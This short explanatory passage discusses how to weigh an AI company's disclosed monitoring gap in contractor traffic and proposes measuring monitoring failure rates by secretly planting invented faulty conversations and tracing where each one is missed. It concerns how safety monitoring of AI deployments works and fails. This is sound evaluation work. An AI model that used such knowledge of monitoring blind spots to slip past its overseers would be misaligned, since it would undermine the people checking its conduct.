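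How much a case should change someone's opinion depends on what they expected beforehand. Anthropic considers undiscovered gaps more likely after finding the gap in its contractor traffic. Mowshowitz had already expected mistakes at least as bad, and his opinion of the company improved moderately after reading its risk report because it had disclosed them. He adds that this depends on the company not having left out the worst mistakes.

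A company could estimate how often its monitoring fails by planting faults. Suppose it inserts 100 invented conversations containing wrong doses into its traffic, without telling the reviewers, and follows each one through the four steps. If 60 of them lead to the right action, the monitoring probably handles between 50% and 69% of such faults correctly, and the company can see at which step each of the other 40 failed. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the staff who plant them would need to include some that the designers of the monitoring had not thought of.
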